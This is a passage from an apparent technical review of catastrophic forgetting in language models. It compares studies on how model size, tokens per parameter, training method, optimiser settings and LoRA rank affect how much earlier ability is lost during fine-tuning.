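| 1.1 billion | 27.2%, 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7%, 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0%, 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1%, 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 26.8% |

The domain knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. All four models ended close to that level, and the largest fell furthest because it started highest. Luo and colleagues also suggest that stronger initial performance may explain the trend.

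Reading comprehension is more informative because the scores started well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. By the end, the smallest model had lost 81% of its above-chance accuracy, the middle two 71% and 73%, and the largest 66%, so the largest forgot least by this measure. The larger models also finished with higher scores on reading comprehension and reasoning, so a fixed accuracy requirement would favour them.

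Forgetting varied more among models of about the same size than among the four sizes of BLOOMZ. At around 7 billion parameters, forgetting of domain knowledge was 13.5% for BLOOM, 18.4% for BLOOMZ, 18.1% for Alpaca and 34.6% for LLaMA. BLOOMZ and Alpaca are versions of BLOOM and LLaMA further trained on instructions. Luo and colleagues conclude that such training can reduce later forgetting, but only the comparison between LLaMA and Alpaca supports this, since BLOOMZ forgot more than BLOOM.

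### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model can forget less because it learned less of the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, accounted for this by training many versions of each model with different settings. They plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on general benchmarks and traced the best trade-off between the two.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size, and high accuracy on chemistry always came with a substantial loss of other abilities. The comparison covers only one new task. Shenfeld and colleagues list Luo and colleagues among earlier studies that found less forgetting in larger models, but Luo and colleagues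 reported more.

The training method made a clear difference. In the 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on new tasks with little forgetting. It trains the model on its own answers and rewards the correct ones, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from elsewhere. Forgetting closely followed how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved, measured as

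$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities for each answer, $\pi$ gives the fine-tuned model's, and the average runs over inputs $x$ from the new task. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. Supervised examples that mostly use one answer might move the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.51. Reinforcement learning has no reason to move them, since both answers earn the reward. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models.

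In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of sizes and abilities. They fine-tuned seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They then measured changes on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and instruction following. Overall, forgetting had no consistent relationship with model size.

Some abilities, including mathematics and citing sources accurately, faded more in smaller models. For others, the loss depended more on the model family than on size. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, performance in other languages fell by up to 29% in Llama models, while Gemma was largely unaffected. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16% of its multilingual performance in one legal fine-tuning run, although its score on a standard knowledge test rose slightly. Testing a large model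 on a single benchmark could therefore miss what it has forgotten.

Thede and colleagues also found that training on preferences between pairs of answers caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In a comparison designed to rule out differences in data, the average decline was 2.7% with preference training and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning. Their comparison of model sizes has two weaknesses. All the models used the same training settings, which may have suited some sizes better than others, and the 80-billion-parameter model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token.

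### Less new training per parameter

A larger model may also forget less because it has received less new training relative to its size. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models from the Pythia family on 40 million tokens of Korean text, where a token is a word or part of a word. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss, in nats, on English text and computer code. A rise of 0.1 nats lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 10%, on a geometric average, and a rise of 1.45 nats lowers it to less than a quarter of its original value.

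| Pythia model | New tokens per parameter | Forgetting, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.247 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The smallest model forgot 3.1 nats at the learning rate Han and colleagues first selected for it, but that run had collapsed, so the table gives its result at a learning rate ten times lower. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the second column is 40 million divided by the model's size. These results alone therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the amount of training per parameter, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

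The researchers trained the two largest models on 160 million tokens to find out whether large models would forget more with more training. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, forgetting grew from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in the 12-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the largest models forget little because the models are "underfed".

That conclusion is only partly supported. At 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had seen 0.023 new tokens per parameter, close to the 0.028 of the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the table. It forgot 0.31 nats, compared with 0.47 for the smaller model, which narrowed the gap from more than fourfold to about one and a half times. But most of the narrowing was already present at 40 million tokens, before the extra training data. By then the larger model had forgotten 0.24 nats, over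 twice as much as in the run in the table. The longer run was still partway through its learning-rate schedule at that point, so the size of the training steps may explain the difference.

The choice of new data could reverse the size effect. When Han and colleagues used mathematics instead of Korean, the 1.4-billion-parameter model forgot slightly more than the 410-million-parameter one (0.056 nats against 0.043). With computer code, the two models forgot almost the same amount. Each model forgot more when a larger share of the tokens in the old text was rare or absent in the new data. That share was highest for Korean.

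Much of the damage came from how the optimiser handled those missing tokens. At each step, training slightly lowers the scores of tokens that aren't the correct answer. A token that never appears in the new data gets only these small downward pushes. The Adam optimiser rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a steady gradient $g$ moves a weight by about

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

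where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is normally $10^{-8}$. A gradient of $10^{-7}$ then produces 91% of a full step. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts this to 0.1%, while a gradient of $10^{-3}$ still produces 91%.

Making this change in the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models generally learned Korean just as well, although the 410-million-parameter model learned much less in some runs. The change adds no parameters, so this part of the forgetting came from interference rather than a lack of capacity.

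### When pretraining fills the model

The number of pretraining tokens per parameter also matters. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two language models with 6 million parameters each, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes to the models' predictions on text like their pretraining data.

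The first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second could not do both. With a weak penalty it learned Spanish but lost English, and with a strong one it kept English but learned less Spanish. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model to convergence on mixtures of the two languages, it could not reach a low loss on both. This failure of joint training is stronger evidence of a capacity limit than forgetting alone would be.

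The penalty needs no stored data, because a language model can generate text resembling what it trained on. In a test with a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics, penalising changes on generated text worked about as well as penalising them on real pretraining text. Both reduced forgetting far more than increasing the model's size alone.

Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones still forgot less, with or without the penalty. But a larger model usually needs less data to reach a given loss, so it also finishes pretraining with fewer tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues regard both larger size and fewer tokens per parameter as sources of spare capacity, but they didn't measure how much information each model had stored. Most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so these experiments don't show how close large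 models are to saturation.

The same issue affects the Pythia results. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter for the smallest in the table and 25 for the largest. The small models may therefore have been closer to capacity before they were trained on any Korean. Chakraborty and Raghavan also trained their language models on a fixed amount of data, about 200 billion tokens each across four sources in turn. That is 25,000 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 1,500 for the larger. The larger model's lower losses could reflect its size, its spare capacity or better predictions from the start.

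Pretraining also affects forgetting in ways unrelated to capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a higher learning rate in pretraining and a lower one in fine-tuning both reduced forgetting, even among models with the same pretraining loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used an optimiser designed to find weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. The resulting models had a pretraining loss similar to or worse than that of ordinary models, but a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. This advantage did not shrink as the models got larger.

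### How many bits a parameter stores

Marek and colleagues estimate the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on two earlier studies. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits in 2024, and John Morris and colleagues about 3.6 in 2025. Both figures are well below the eight bits per parameter used for illustration in the first section.

The two studies measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and counted the information in the facts the models learned, such as birth dates and employers. The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences and calculated how much better the models predicted them than chance. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any improvement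 must come from memorisation. A model of biographies also has to learn the form of the sentences and connect each fact with the right name, so Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure is not surprising.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. At 3.6 bits, it can store 450 megabytes. The weights themselves take up 2 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so the usable memory is between an eighth and a quarter of that size.

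Dividing this total by the size of a task gives the number of tasks the model can hold only if the tasks are pure memorisation. Suppose each task assigns one of ten random labels to each of a million items. Each label carries 3.3 bits, so a task needs 3.3 million bits, and the model could hold about 600 such tasks at 2 bits per parameter or 1,080 at 3.6. This assumes that the model stores nothing else and that training uses all its capacity. A pretrained model has already filled part of that capacity.

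Most tasks have rules, which take far less space to store than a list of answers. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in sequence, beginning with the addition of three-digit numbers. Storing the answers to all million possible sums as an arbitrary list would take about 11 million bits, but at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the model could store only 4 to 8 million bits. It still learned addition, and then learned to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. Training on generated examples of the earlier tasks kept it from forgetting them.

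The number of bits a task needs also depends on which features the model can reuse, so learning an unfamiliar language may take far more bits than learning a task close to the pretraining data.

### Keeping rare tasks during pretraining

Forgetting can also happen within pretraining, when a model sees a task so rarely that other training erases it in between. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed this in a linear model that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features of different strengths. The value of keeping feature $j$ of task $k$ is

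$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of the feature. A model with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ most valuable ones.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature of strength 1. The common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's feature is worth 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore uses them all on the common task, even though one feature would solve the rare task completely, while a model with room for five also learns the rare task.

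The same competition occurs during training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented a batch of it, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next one. Wide models kept more of it and built on it, because the common tasks produced only weak gradients once the models had learned them well. Similarly, among OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned rare and complex tasks added to the pretraining data.

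This is a good reason to expect larger models to retain more tasks from one mixed dataset. It doesn't apply directly to tasks learned in sequence, because examples of the rare task keep appearing during pretraining, while a model trained on tasks in sequence normally doesn't see old ones again.

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which early data makes later data harder to learn. They first trained fully connected networks to memorise random labels for images, then trained them mostly on correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than identical ones that had used correct labels from the start, while wide networks were almost unaffected. The units used for the two tasks also overlapped less in the wide networks.

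Language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters had a higher final loss on English if they spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish than if they trained on English throughout. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to limited capacity, because they increased the amount of data along with the size of the model.

Their training schedule doesn't support that explanation well. The smallest model saw about 2.9 bytes of text per parameter and the largest 1.4, so the data grew more slowly than the models. Both figures are far below the 20 tokens per parameter at which Marek and colleagues' small model still had plenty of spare capacity. The models that started with English also received more than twice as many English batches, which could account for much of their advantage. Replacing 30% of all batches with English improved the other models' final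 English loss, but it also gave them 50% more English training.

### Adapter rank and longer sequences

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model by training only a small addition to it. The most common method, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. The rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, limits how many directions the new training can change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

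Researchers can therefore change the rank to vary the trainable capacity without changing the size of the model. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Thede and colleagues found that higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting. Merging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones produced a similar trade-off.

But a low rank doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In Marek and colleagues' 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. With Qwen 2.5 at 0.5 billion parameters, Han and colleagues found that a rank of 16 reduced forgetting by 12% and learning by 27%. When they also let the output layer train freely at the same learning rate, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. Much of the protection had therefore come from leaving that layer frozen.

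These experiments varied the rank in only one round of fine-tuning. The other language-model studies used short sequences. Chakraborty and Raghavan trained models of two sizes on four text sources, and Luo and colleagues trained models of four sizes on five tasks. Neither study added tasks until joint training failed, so neither measured the joint ceiling at any size. A test like the one proposed for wide networks could show whether that ceiling rises with size, if every model were pretrained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The learning rate would also need to be tuned separately at each size, since the Pythia runs show that it can affect forgetting as much as the amount of data does.
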